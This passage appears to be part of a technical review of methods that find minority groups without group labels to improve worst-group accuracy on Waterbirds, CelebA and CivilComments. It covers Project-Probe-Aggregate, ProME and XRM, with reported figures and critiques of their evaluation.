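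Han and Zou compared these inferred groups with groups based on ERM errors, using the same second-round methods. With subsetting, switching to the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 83.5% on Waterbirds and from 78.5% to 86.1% on CelebA. With upsampling, it raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.2% on CelebA but only from 83.8% to 84.1% on Waterbirds. Han and Zou list their method among those that need no group labels, but they decided when to stop training using worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. Their second dataset was also the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds by design on Waterbirds.

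Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, make the first model worse at the task on purpose. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" has a direction there. If the rows of a matrix Z are the directions for the class names, multiplying an image's feature vector by

$$\Pi=I-Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes the part that lies along them. A linear classifier trained on the remainder has less information about the bird and has to rely more on the background. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, on the condition that the spurious feature is positively correlated with what the projection removes.

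On Waterbirds, with CLIP features, this biased classifier found 80.4% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, and that group made up 44.3% of its errors. The figures for Just Train Twice with the same features were 78.6% and 24.1%. The two methods therefore found almost the same number of these birds, but the biased classifier selected about 100 images in total, while Just Train Twice selected about 180.

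The second round trains a new linear layer on the full CLIP features to predict both the label and whether the biased classifier was wrong, correcting for the number of examples in each combination. The method then sums the weights for each label. This removes the need to choose how much to upweight the errors. Zhu and colleagues report better average worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that train without group labels.

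### Whether precision still matters after the last layer is retrained

Better selection of minority examples may help little if group-labelled data are available for the last layer. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains briefly with ERM, then measures how much closer each training example lies to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the data at the median of this margin and continues training the whole network, penalizing differences in performance between the two halves. Finally, it retrains the last layer on group-balanced validation data.

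The low-margin half contains many exceptions to the shortcut, but the reported share of 68% on Waterbirds can't come from the training set. Only 240 training images have a misleading background, so they can make up at most 10% of either half. The figure probably refers to the test images, where half of the backgrounds are misleading.

Wang and colleagues also varied how they split the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after they retrained the last layer.

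| Split based on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the network being trained | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Loss in the network being trained | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Margin in a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| Margin in the network being trained, but no penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

The differences of up to 12 points almost disappeared, and the simple loss did at least as well as the margin. The labelled validation data were much harder to replace. In another test, retraining the last layer on balanced training data instead of validation data lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.5% to 73.8% on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 training images, and from 89.4% to 87.6% on CelebA, where it has 1,387.

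In its main results, ProME reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its lead over Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining after plain ERM is at most one point on the two image benchmarks. Its 8.6-point lead on CivilComments comes from comparing separate experiments with different settings.

XRM has the most encouraging results in Wang and colleagues' comparison for developers who have no group labels, even for validation. It infers the groups and then applies group DRO. Its published scores are 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments. The CelebA and CivilComments scores are as good as those of group DRO with true group labels for every training example.
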